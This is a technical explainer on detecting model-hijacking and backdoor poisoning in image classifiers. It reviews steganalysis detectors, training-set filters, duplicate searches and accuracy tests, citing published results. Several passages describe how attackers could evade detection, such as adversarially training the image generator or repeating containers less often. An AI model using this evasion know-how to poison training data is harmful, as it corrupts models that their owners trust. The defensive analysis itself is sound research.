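In steganography, the clean picture is called the cover (the container, in hijacking), the data hidden in it is the payload, and the resulting picture is the stego image. Detecting stego images is called steganalysis.

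An ordinary image classifier is poorly suited to this job because it learns to recognise objects and ignore faint noise. A steganalysis network is built to detect that noise. It usually starts with high-pass filters, which remove the smooth content of a picture and keep the fine detail. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 120, 122 and 124. A simple high-pass filter predicts the middle pixel from the average of its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the residual, which is 0 here. If hiding a message raises the middle pixel to 123, its brightness changes by less than 1%, but the residual rises from 0 to 1.

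Real networks use many such filters. Sharp edges in the photograph also leave large residuals, so some networks clip large values to keep them from masking the small ones. The remaining layers form a classifier that scores the picture from patterns in the residuals. Researchers train the network on labelled covers and stego images. The older method, SRM+EC, also starts from residuals, but it summarises them in hand-designed statistics and passes these to a group of simple classifiers.

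The way an image is represented can greatly affect whether a detector catches a backdoor trigger. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) converted each image with the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Natural photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns, while the triggers they examined added many fine ones. On CIFAR-10, a detector caught between 90% and 100% of the altered images when it used the transformed versions, depending on the trigger, and between 0% and 72% when it used raw pixels.

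Zeng and colleagues trained their detector without examples of the triggers it had to find. They used clean images and copies damaged in five ways, with white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. A defender who has never seen a fused image could start the same way.

### SADBench's results on familiar images

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced SADBench, a benchmark that tests eight detectors against twelve ways of hiding data. Seven hide one picture inside another. They include DeepMIH, which uses an invertible network (one that can run backwards to recover the hidden picture), and CRoSS, which generates a new picture instead of altering an existing one. The other five hide text, and include the methods introduced in *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) and *SteganoGAN* (Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019).

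The covers came from the ALASKA#2 and DIV2K collections. The payloads were hateful memes and harmful instructions, because Sun and colleagues wanted to test the kind of content an attacker might hide from a moderator. The test sets contained equal numbers of covers and stego images.

Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags images at random half the time scores about 0.5, and one that flags every image scores 0.667. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean that the detector has learned nothing. The table gives some of the results on ALASKA#2. (A higher PSNR means a closer match to the cover.)

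| Method | Payload | PSNR (dB) | SRM+EC | SRNet | StegNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | Image | 44.1 | 0.588 | 0.447 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| StegFormer | Image | 42.0 | 0.589 | 0.459 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| DS | Image | 32.6 | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| CRoSS | Image | 19.9 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CLPSTNet | Text | 41.6 | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| SteganoGAN | Text | 40.2 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
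| HiDDeN | Text | 33.0 | 0.516 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

DeepMIH changes a typical pixel by only about 1.6 grey levels, but StegNet and SiaStegNet detected nearly all of its images. StegNet's accuracy was 99.7%, so the distance between DeepMIH's images and their covers is at least about 0.99. On the same images, SRM+EC's accuracy was 52.0% and SRNet's was 50.1%. A researcher who had tried only those two would probably have called DeepMIH undetectable.

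A high PSNR did not make an image harder to detect. DS changes pixels by about 6 grey levels, nearly four times as much as DeepMIH, yet StegNet was slightly worse at detecting it. The gap was wider on DIV2K, where StegNet scored 0.942 on DS and 0.995 on DeepMIH.

These scores don't show whether the detectors would be usable when attacks are rare. Sun and colleagues report F1, accuracy and AUC, but no detection rate at a low false positive rate, and their test set is too small to measure very low false positive rates. They took 7,200 pictures from ALASKA#2 and kept a fifth for testing, which gave them 1,440 clean covers. If a detector raised no false alarms on those covers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would still be about 0.2%. At that rate, if one query in 10,000 were fused, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every fused query it caught.

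### New covers, new methods and new weights

All the scores above come from detectors trained and tested on the same hiding method and the same collection of covers. Sun and colleagues also tested the detectors with either the method or the collection changed.

| Detector | What changed | Trained on | Tested on | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | Covers | DS in ALASKA#2 | DS in DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
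| StegNet | Covers | CLPSTNet in DIV2K | CLPSTNet in ALASKA#2 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| SiaStegNet | Covers | CLPSTNet in DIV2K | CLPSTNet in ALASKA#2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | Method | StegFormer | DeepMIH | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | Method | HiDDeN | SteganoGAN | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Some detectors held up much better. Most of the neural ones stayed close to perfect on PRIS and CRoSS when the covers changed. XuNet, trained only on CRoSS, scored 0.88 on HiNet and 0.74 on DeepMIH. Sun and colleagues suggest that a detector transfers when two methods leave similar traces. When they switched the payload from pictures to text or the reverse, each detector's average F1 was between 0.10 and 0.30.

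An F1 of 0.03 on a balanced test set means that the detector flagged at most 3% of the stego images, whereas random flagging would give an F1 of about 0.5. The traces may still have affected the detector's score without pushing it over the old threshold. If so, a defender could recover some of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold on clean pictures from the new source. The AUC would show whether this is possible, but Sun and colleagues report only F1 for these tests.

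Zeng and colleagues found the opposite problem: their detector flagged too many clean images. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of traffic signs. It still caught between 96% and nearly 100% of the altered pictures, but its accuracy fell to about 68%, which on a balanced test set means that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Even on CIFAR-10, its false positive rate was about 2%, which is already too high for screening queries.

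A detector can fail even when the hiding method and the kind of cover image stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tested HiDDeN against ATS, an existing steganalysis program. When ATS could use the exact network that had made the stego images, it was right 98% of the time. They then gave it five copies of HiDDeN that differed only in their random starting weights, and its accuracy on images from a sixth copy was 50%.

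The sixth copy's images may still have been distinguishable from clean ones, since the 98% result shows a distance of at least 0.96 for a network of the same design. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that each copy leaves its own pattern of distortion, so ATS had learned the wrong patterns.

Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues ran a similar test on SteganoGAN with a neural detector and got a better result for the defender. At two hidden bits per pixel, the detector's AUC was about 0.8 on images from a copy of SteganoGAN it hadn't been trained on. Training it on more copies made no clear difference. They take this as a sign that an outsider would struggle to detect SteganoGAN, but 0.8 is well above chance.

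### How much of this applies to fused images

Nobody has run these detectors on fused images, so anything said about hijacking here is inference.

The main reason to expect fused images to be harder to detect is that they need to carry less information, and a smaller payload needs a smaller change to the image, other things being equal. A receiver of hidden text has to recover the whole message, and Sun and colleagues note that a single sentence can take thousands of bits. With a fused news article, the model only has to recover which of five topics the article belongs to, which takes about 2.3 bits.

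But the current attacks hide more than the class. Their semantic loss favors fused images that reproduce a long list of features. In the 2022 attacks, Salem and colleagues took these features from the second-to-last layer of MobileNetV2, which outputs 1,280 numbers. The attacker needs only the class, so most of this information is useless to them, but trying to encode it may still change the image.

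The attacker also can't train a decoder to recover the payload. DeepMIH and SteganoGAN train the hiding and recovery parts together, so they can learn any faint code that works. A hijacker has to rely on an ordinary classifier, trained by someone else, to learn the code from a few thousand examples. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack worked well even when the victim was a simple network that reached only 53% accuracy on the original task. If a network that weak can learn to read the payload, a detector designed to find faint traces should be able to learn to detect it.

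Fused images also have visible noise, unlike the best stego images. This probably helps a detector, although the DS results show that larger changes aren't always easier to detect.

The network that makes fused images may itself leave traces in them. The Camouflager and the Blender both end in four transposed convolution layers, which enlarge a small grid of numbers step by step into a full picture. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of enlargement leaves unnatural fine patterns in the output of image generators. Their detector caught every face picture in which a generator had created the trigger, for example by adding a smile.

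Small images might make detection harder. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels in which to find faint traces. Zeng and colleagues found backdoor triggers easier to separate in larger images, though their detector also worked on CIFAR-10.

A good detector would very likely work if it could train on fused images from the attacker's own Camouflager or Blender. It is much less clear whether it would work on images from an unfamiliar one. Defenders can make their own training examples because both research groups have published their code, but their copy of the network will have different weights from the attacker's, and ATS fell to 50% when the weights differed in this way.

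An attacker who reuses a Blender to save money makes the attacks easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Blender is expensive to train and show that one can serve several attacks, even with a different hidden task or different containers. But a defender who obtains fused images from one of those attacks can train a detector on the traces that Blender leaves and use it against the others.

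### Training the Blender against a detector

Zhang and colleagues propose, as future work, to remove the remaining noise with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell fused images from containers while the Blender trains. Training would penalise the Blender for every fused image that the discriminator recognised, so the Blender would learn to make images that the discriminator could not tell from containers.

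In steganography, SteganoGAN already trains its hiding network alongside a critic, a small network that scores how natural a picture looks. The hiding network minimises the sum of three losses: one for errors in the recovered message, one for the pixel difference from the cover, and one from the critic. Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues tested the resulting images with StegExpose, which combines several older statistical tests. StegExpose reached an AUC of only 0.59, even with 4.4 hidden bits per pixel.

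Newer detectors do much better. On SADBench, StegNet and SiaStegNet scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on SteganoGAN across the two cover collections, with an AUC of about 0.96. These were still their lowest scores among the five text methods, so SteganoGAN's critic may have helped it evade detection. But HiDDeN also used adversarial training, and the same two detectors scored 0.998 on it with ALASKA#2 covers. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate the effect of adversarial training.

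Adversarial training has a clearer effect on what people can see. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of HiDDeN that had to survive cropping, blurring and compression, and only the version without an adversary left visible artifacts. A discriminator would probably improve the Blender's pictures in the same way, which would make a curator's inspection even less useful.

Training the hiding network against a critic would not necessarily defeat a new detector. The network learns to evade only that particular critic, and SteganoGAN's has just four convolution layers and no built-in high-pass filters. A defender who obtains some of the finished images can train a larger detector on them, and the attacker can't change images that are already in a training set. The attacker could use a stronger discriminator from the start, perhaps StegNet, but nobody knows how well the hidden task would then work.

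Attackers could also choose different containers. *Steganographic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that hiding data in generated pictures instead of photographs cut the accuracy of one steganalysis method almost to chance. This result is for one detector, so it is weak evidence of what a better one could do.

### The missing experiment

The basic test would be to train detectors on fused images and clean photographs from the same collection. Success would show that fused images are detectable, but not whether the detector responds to the hidden content or only to the texture that the decoder leaves on everything it produces.

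As in the test with people, a control group would separate these explanations. The controls would be containers passed through the same encoder and decoder without a payload. A detector that can't tell fused images from these controls might still catch this attack, but it could also flag innocent pictures that have passed through a similar network, such as one that removes noise.

Making the controls takes some care, because a trained Blender always needs text features as input. The researcher could give it the same neutral features every time, but an input unlike any in its training might produce odd artifacts. They could instead train a second Blender with the visual loss alone. It would not be trained to hide anything, but its weights would differ, so its images might have a different texture. Using both kinds of control would show whether the choice matters.

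The Yelp attack uses 100 containers, each in about fifty fused images, so a random split would put near-copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. The detector could then score well by memorising the 100 photographs. All the images from one container should go into the same set, and the clean group should include the original containers. Every group also needs the same resizing and file format.

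A realistic test would use an attack that the detector has not seen. A researcher could train the detector on fused images from the 2022 attacks and test it on those from the Blender, then repeat the test with new random weights and a different photograph collection. Changing these one at a time would show which change lowers the detector's accuracy. The test should include several detectors, such as StegNet, SiaStegNet and one based on the cosine transform, because the failure of a single detector would prove little.

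The main result should be the share of fused images that the detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, with the threshold set beforehand on separate clean images. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are just about enough to measure a rate of 0.1%. The researcher would expect 10 false alarms, and a count of 10 would put the true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 with similar precision would take about 100,000 clean images.

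Training and running a detector would take little computing time. Sun and colleagues trained each detector in half an hour or less on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and most then needed about 1.5 milliseconds per image. At that speed, a curator could scan the 55,000 training images of the Yelp attack in under a minute and a half.

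## Whether screening the training set finds the fused images

A curator who holds the training set can check the labels as well as the pixels. A fused image is labeled for the hidden task, so a picture of a horse may have the label "airplane". A filter that compares pictures with their labels could catch the mismatch even if the disguise is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues tested two training-set filters on their attack, while Salem and colleagues tested none. One filter nearly wiped out the hidden task but also damaged the original task. The other left the attack working in most cases.

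### Labels that do not fit the picture

In the Yelp attack, about 4,500 of the 5,000 fused images have the wrong label for the picture. A curator could flag every image whose label differs from the prediction of a classifier from a trusted source. If that classifier is correct on about 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs and gives each fused image the same class as its container, the curator would flag about 4,500 fused images and 5,000 of the 50,000 clean ones. Nearly half of the flagged images would then be fused.

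Most of the 500 fused images it missed would be ones whose labels happen to fit the picture, such as an airplane that carries a 1-star review. These are probably close to harmless, because the model can get them right by recognising the airplane, so they teach it little about reviews.

The check becomes much stronger if the curator knows who supplied each image. The classifier's predictions would differ from the labels for about two of 20 images sampled from an honest contributor, and for about 18 of 20 sampled from the attacker.

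An attacker can weaken this signal by choosing containers that are hard to identify.

The curator can't train the trusted classifier on the suspect data, but public ones exist. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, which can estimate how well a picture fits any class name. For an image *x* with the label *y*, their score is

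$$S = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

where *p* is the probability that CLIP gives to that label. A label that CLIP considers 95% likely scores 0.05, and one that it considers 0.1% likely scores 6.9. The method flags the images with the highest scores, along with any that the owner's own model has learned unusually well after five epochs. It then retrains the model on images that look clean and makes it unlearn the flagged ones.

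Xu and colleagues tested this on eleven backdoor attacks, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. The average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Two of the eleven attacks change only the labels and leave the images unaltered, so a pixel detector would miss them. Their success rates fell from 99.2% to 0.5% and from 100% to 0.0%.

This is encouraging for defending against hijacking, where the labels are wrong in the same way. Even if CLIP misclassifies the fused images, its errors shouldn't favour the attacker's label, because the table that pairs reviews with labels is arbitrary. But hijacking was not among the eleven attacks, and it isn't clear how much the label check contributed to the defence's success. The defence still cut the attack success rate to 0.7% with a version of CLIP that was right only 7.5% of the time, which suggests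 that the other steps also help.

The method also flags a preset share of the images. In the standard 2022 attack, fused images make up 44% of the combined set, and about 40% of the set has a wrong label. A filter that removed only the highest-scoring 10% of images would leave at least three quarters of the mislabeled images in place. A curator who looked at the scores would notice the problem, because a normal set would not have CLIP scores that mark about 40% of its labels as suspect.

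Nobody seems to have tested this filter, or any other training-set filter newer than the two in *Vera Verto*, on a mix of fused and clean images. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were no dedicated defences against hijacking.

### The centroid filter

One of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested comes from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. It works as follows:

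1. Average the clean images of each class to get the centre of that class, called the centroid. Each image is a list of numbers, either its pixels or its features inside a network.
2. For each training image, measure the distance to the centroid of the class on its label.
3. Discard the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The filter therefore keeps an image *x* with the label *y* only if

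$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y$$

where $\mu_y$ is the centroid and $r_y$ the threshold. Steinhardt and colleagues combined this with a second test for tasks with two classes. It draws a line between the two centroids and discards images that lie too far along it. Zhang and colleagues describe only the first test.

The filter in effect checks labels. It compares a fused dog labeled "airplane" with the average airplane, and the dog should be far from it. Zhang and colleagues tried the filter with both text tasks (Yelp and Sogou) and all three image collections, and the attack success rate fell almost to random guessing every time.

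Filtering also reduced utility by around 15% on average. That would take their CIFAR-10 classifier from 93% to below 80%, a loss few owners would accept as a precaution. Utility probably fell because the filter also discards clean images that are unusual for their class, such as an airplane seen from below, which the model needs to learn what airplanes can look like. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data. Zhang and colleagues don't report their threshold or how many clean and fused images the filter discarded, so its false positive rate is unknown.

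The lost utility doesn't matter to a curator who only wants to know whether an attack is under way. They can use the distances to choose which images to inspect, without changing the training set.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the filter needs clean data, which can be hard to get. Steinhardt and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and let an attacker add poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data (23% of the combined set). The error rate stayed at or below 4% when the filter used the true centroids. Without clean data, the filter computed the centroids from the poisoned set, which let the attacker shift them and raise the error rate to 40%.

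Fused images move a class's centroid, although they aren't designed to. If the class contains *c* clean images and *f* fused ones, the centroid moves *f*/(*c* + *f*) of the way from the average clean image to the average fused image. The table applies this formula to the labels that the hidden task uses in each published attack.

| Hidden task and training set | Clean images per label | Fused images per label | Shift of the centroid |
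|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp in CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| MNIST in CIFAR-10 (2022) | 5,000 | about 4,000 | about 44% |
| Yelp in STL-10 | about 500 | 1,000 | about 67% |

A shift of 17% would probably leave the filter usable without clean data. On STL-10 the filter would not work without clean data, because two thirds of the images labeled "airplane" would be fused.

The need for clean data may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a centroid is an average, and a few hundred images are enough to make it quite precise. A curator could check that many per class by hand in an afternoon.

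### EPIC and isolated gradients

The other filter, EPIC, needs no clean data and works during training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) designed it in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* to remove images whose effect on the model differs from that of every other image in their class. They measure this effect with the gradient, a list of numbers describing how an image would change the model at the next training step.

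1. Train the model on all the data for a warm-up period, for example 10 epochs.
2. Compute a gradient for every image. To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient at the input to the network's last layer.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign each image to the nearest medoid in its class.
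5. Drop every medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.
6. Train for a few more epochs on what is left, then repeat from step 2.

EPIC worked well against the attacks that Yang and colleagues designed it to stop. In one, called Gradient Matching, the attacker slightly alters 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%) so that the model will misclassify one chosen picture. EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from about 95% to 90%.

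Zhang and colleagues tested EPIC against the Yelp attack with the same three image collections. It lowered the success rate, but the attack remained effective in most cases. They did not test EPIC on Sogou.

The algorithm itself suggests why. For a standard classifier, the gradient in step 2 is

$$g = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

where *W* holds the weights of the last layer, *p* is the list of probabilities that the model predicts, and *y* is a list with a 1 at the image's label and 0 everywhere else. Two images with the same label and the same predictions have the same gradient, no matter what they show.

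If the model confidently classifies every fused dog as a dog after the warm-up, all the fused dogs labelled "airplane" have nearly the same gradient. The Yelp attack should contain about 100 of them, since about ten of the containers show dogs, each appears in about 50 fused images, and one fifth of those have that label. EPIC drops only images whose gradients are isolated, so it should keep these. Once the model has learned the hidden task, its predictions match the attacker's labels, so the gradients of the fused images shrink towards zero and group with those of the clean images it has already learned.

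Real predictions vary more than this, which may explain why EPIC had some effect. Nobody has measured the gradients of fused images, so the explanation remains an inference. It does fit Yang and colleagues' view that an attack would have to produce clusters of effective poisons to get past EPIC. They expected this to be difficult, and found that starting from similar photographs was not enough. But the poisons in their main tests keep their correct labels, whereas fused images share wrong labels, which is enough to group them.

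A hijacking attack also depends on far more images than Gradient Matching does. Only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images in Gradient Matching were responsible for the attack's success, so EPIC had to find about 40. A hijacking attack spreads its task over thousands of images, and losing some of them only lowers the attack success rate.

### One photograph, fifty times

Repeated containers are another clue, and none of the papers tests it. In the Yelp attack, each of the 100 photographs appears about 50 times. The reviews have five ratings and are paired with photographs at random, so almost every photograph will appear under all five labels, about ten times each. On STL-10, which has 5,000 clean training images, half of the combined set would consist of 100 repeated photographs. The standard 2022 attack used 1,000 containers for 40,000 fused images, or about 40 per container.

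A search for near-duplicates would probably find these groups. 55,000 images make about 1.5 billion pairs, which a modern graphics processor can compare in seconds. The search would work only if two copies are closer to each other than unrelated photographs are.

*Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) gives thresholds for images of this size, chosen to remove copies of CIFAR test images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR came. The procedure first deletes every image within a Euclidean distance of 3.0 of a test image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the figures, this distance corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 grey levels out of 255. It then examines images up to a distance of 7.8 and deletes those that also score as very similar to the test image on LPIPS and SSIM.

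Two fused images from the same container would fall under the first threshold if each differed from the container by less than about 10 grey levels (a PSNR above about 28 dB) and the differences were independent. The Blender's images have only faint artifacts, so many pairs would probably qualify. LPIPS and SSIM are of little use to a curator who has a single fused image, but they are useful here because the curator can compare the copies with one another.

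A loose threshold would produce many false matches. Under an earlier definition of a near-duplicate, 80 Million Tiny Images contained nearly 14 million duplicates of the 10,000 test images. Clean collections also contain real duplicates. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have near-duplicates in the training set.

Labels help separate innocent copies from fused ones. Ordinary copies of a photograph should share a label, including the flipped or cropped copies that people add to enlarge a training set. Fifty copies of one dog photo under five different labels are hard to explain innocently, and a curator would need to open only one such group to become suspicious. The group would also supply the fused images from the attacker's own Blender that a pixel detector needs for training.

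Existing data-cleaning tools look for both near-duplicates and label errors. SelfClean, introduced in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), trains a network on the suspect collection without using the labels, then measures distances between the images' features. According to *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), SelfClean ranks pairs of images by distance to find near-duplicates. To find label errors, it compares each image's distance to images with the same label with its distance to images with other labels.

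Hijacking could partly defeat the second test. The fused dog labelled "airplane" has about nine near-copies with the same label and about 40 with other labels. It is very close to both groups, so it looks less out of place than a single mislabelled dog among airplanes would. The duplicate search should therefore be run before the second test.

*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of skin photographs for such tools, also shows that people can confirm large groups of copies with limited effort. If every copy of an image is closer to it than any other image is, annotators can find all the groups with at most two judgements per image. For the 55,000 images of the Yelp attack, that would be at most 110,000 judgements.

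Some evidence suggests that closeness can expose poisoned images. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that lowers a model's accuracy with poisoned images that lie close together. A filter that looks for unusually close neighbours separated them perfectly from clean images in tests with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Another of their filters, which relies on poisoned images lying near the average of the target class, would not work on fused images because most of those look like another class.

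Hijacking does not require repeated containers, though. When Salem and colleagues hid the CelebA task in a CIFAR-10 model, increasing the number of containers from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the copies of each from 40 to four and lowered the attack success rate from 73.7% to 65.8%. Most groups of four would still have conflicting labels, but they would be easier to overlook.

### Distilled datasets

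Most of these checks rely on a clean majority or on knowing what a normal image looks like. The distilled sets in the Osmosis Distillation attack have no clean majority, and clean distilled images can look as strange as fused ones.

The label check is also likely to be weaker. The victim learns the original task from the distilled images alone, and its utility stays within 1.52 percentage points of a model trained on a clean distilled set. That would be very unlikely unless most labels matched their images, so the mismatch that reveals the Yelp attack may be largely absent.

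The centroid filter would need centroids from clean distilled images, since real photographs would be a poor reference for collages. EPIC flags images that are unlike the rest of their class, but a good distilled set has only 50 images per class and little repetition, so its clean images may look isolated too. A curator could distil a trustworthy collection with the same method and compare the results, but downloading a distilled set is supposed to avoid that work.

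An owner who can't screen a distilled set might try to dilute it with real photographs. Shi and colleagues tested mixtures with between 1% and 90% real data. The attack success rate declined only slightly up to 50% real data and fell sharply only above about 70%. Utility improved little until real data exceeded 70%. Their explanation is that the distilled images already contain most of what the model needs for the original task, so a little real data adds almost nothing.

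Shi and colleagues consider the attack robust because owners who use distilled data normally add only a small share of real data. But if the shares refer to numbers of images, adding about 1,170 real images to a ten-class set of 500 distilled ones would make the combined set 70% real, and adding 4,500 would make it 90% real. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An owner with a modest collection of trusted photographs could weaken the hidden task considerably, although someone with that many photographs has less need for a distilled set.

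Diluting the training set with clean data can also make other poisons more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits to a poisoned MNIST training set raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Shi and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single image can change the model at each step and adds random noise. A smaller "privacy budget" means more noise and stronger protection. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network with budgets from 0.5 to 16. At the smallest budgets, both utility and the attack success rate fell to zero or random guessing. Both began to recover at a budget of 4 and were close to their undefended levels at 8. None of these budgets removed the hidden task while preserving the original one.

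This is unsurprising when the model learns both tasks from the same 500 images, because the noise affects everything it learns from them. The noise does less harm when the training set is larger. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the full CIFAR-10 set, a differentially private method cut the success rate of the Gradient Matching attack from 45% to 2%, and the model kept 81% accuracy, down from 95%. The method might not work as well against the Yelp attack, because limiting each image's influence offers little protection when the model learns the same task from 5,000 images.

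## Whether the model gives itself away on clean images

An owner whose training set has passed every check can still test the finished model. Most owners already measure accuracy on clean test images, and a model also trained on a second task might do worse at its original one.

### How large the drop is

Salem and colleagues compared their hijacked models with clean reference models. (The clean accuracies in the table follow from the differences they give.)

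| Attack | Original task | Clean | Hijacked | Difference (points) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Chameleon | CelebA | 80.4% | 81.6% | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| Adverse Chameleon | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 85.9% | −3.8 | 8.2 |
| Adverse Chameleon | CelebA | 80.4% | 84.2% | +3.8 | 5.0 |

The last column divides each difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary from one set of test images to another. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on *n* independent images, it is

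$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and Salem and colleagues used 5,000 for CelebA.

The half-point drop could easily be chance, but the choice of test images could not explain the 3.8-point drop. Salem and colleagues call both negligible, though the larger one means that the model gets 14.1% of images wrong instead of 10.3%, which is 37% more mistakes. Anyone with a clean reference model would notice that. An owner with only 1,000 test images would be less sure, because the same drop would then be 2.6 standard errors.

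On CelebA, the hijacked models were more accurate than the clean one. Salem and colleagues think the extra pictures regularise the model, keeping it from fitting quirks of its training set. A gain of five standard errors also shows that the model has changed, but few owners investigate a model because it is more accurate than expected.

An attacker can shrink the larger drop in utility by using fewer fused images. Reducing them from 40,000 to 20,000 raised utility from 85.9% to 86.7%, but lowered the attack success rate from 73.7% to 63.2%. When the victims were pretrained GoogLeNet and VGG16 networks, utility dropped by less than one point.

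For the text attack, Zhang and colleagues report utilities of 99% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 92% or 93% on STL-10, all less than 2 points below clean models. These figures are too coarse to show whether an owner would notice the drop. On CIFAR-10, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 points, so the drop could be anywhere from zero to more than five standard errors. On MNIST, a drop from 99.5% to 99% would be four standard errors.

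### How much clean models differ from each other

Two clean models trained on the same data also differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several durations. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and the best and worst runs were 6.6 points apart. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a smaller network with 500 random seeds and also found that most accuracies were close together.

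The 0.15 points is less than the 0.23 that the usual formula gives for a single model at this accuracy. The formula assumes a fresh sample of test images each time, but all of Jordan's networks faced the same 10,000. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1 - \varepsilon_i)$$

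An image adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-epoch networks, and Jordan measured 0.149.

The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points (0.15 × √2). The half-point drop is 2.4 standard deviations, which is some evidence that it is real, and the 3.8-point drop is 18. If we use the 4-epoch spread instead, the two drops are 0.6 and 4.8 standard deviations.

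Salem and colleagues' models may vary more from run to run than Jordan's fully trained ones. With CelebA hidden in CIFAR-10, utility was 87.4% with 100 containers, 85.9% with 1,000 and 87.4% with 10,000. Nothing about the attack explains the dip at 1,000. If the dip is chance, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The 3.8-point drop at 1,000 containers would then be about three standard deviations of the difference between two runs, and part of it would be chance, since utility fell only 2.3 points in the other two settings.

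### Why owners rarely have a clean reference model

An owner may have no trusted training data. An owner who had enough trusted pictures to train a good reference model would have had less reason to accept pictures from strangers. Training a second model also costs money.

Published accuracies are a poor baseline for judging whether a model has been hijacked. A clean ResNet-18 scores 88.2% on CIFAR-10 in He and colleagues' tests and 89.7% in Salem and colleagues', while Zhang and colleagues' hijacked ResNet-18 scores 93%. An owner comparing these figures would think the hijacked model was the best of the three. Differences in training can change the same network's accuracy by as much as any drop in the table.

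An owner who knows which supplier each picture came from can also train an extra model for each supplier, leaving out that supplier's pictures. If the attacker is a single supplier, one of these models is clean. Losing honest pictures normally makes a model slightly worse, so a supplier whose removal makes it better is worth investigating. This would expose the attack that lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, but not the attacks on CelebA, where the fused images improved the model.

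### Comparing answers image by image

An owner who does have a reference model can learn more from it by comparing the two models' answers on each image than by comparing their averages. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Let *b* be the number of images that only the reference model gets right and *c* the number that only the suspect model gets right. If the models are equally good, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and

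$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

measures how far they are from that in standard deviations. Jordan's figures imply that two clean 64-epoch networks differ in this way on about 420 of the 10,000 test images. A half-point drop makes *b* − *c* equal to 50, so *z* is about 2.4. This matches the result from the spread between runs, but the owner needs only one reference model to get it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop, the owner would need about 13,000 test images with this method and about 33,000 when comparing averages from separate test sets.

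Any warning sign would be in which images the models disagree on, rather than how many. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them errs, so two clean models with 90% accuracy should give different labels to about 1,000 of the 10,000 images.

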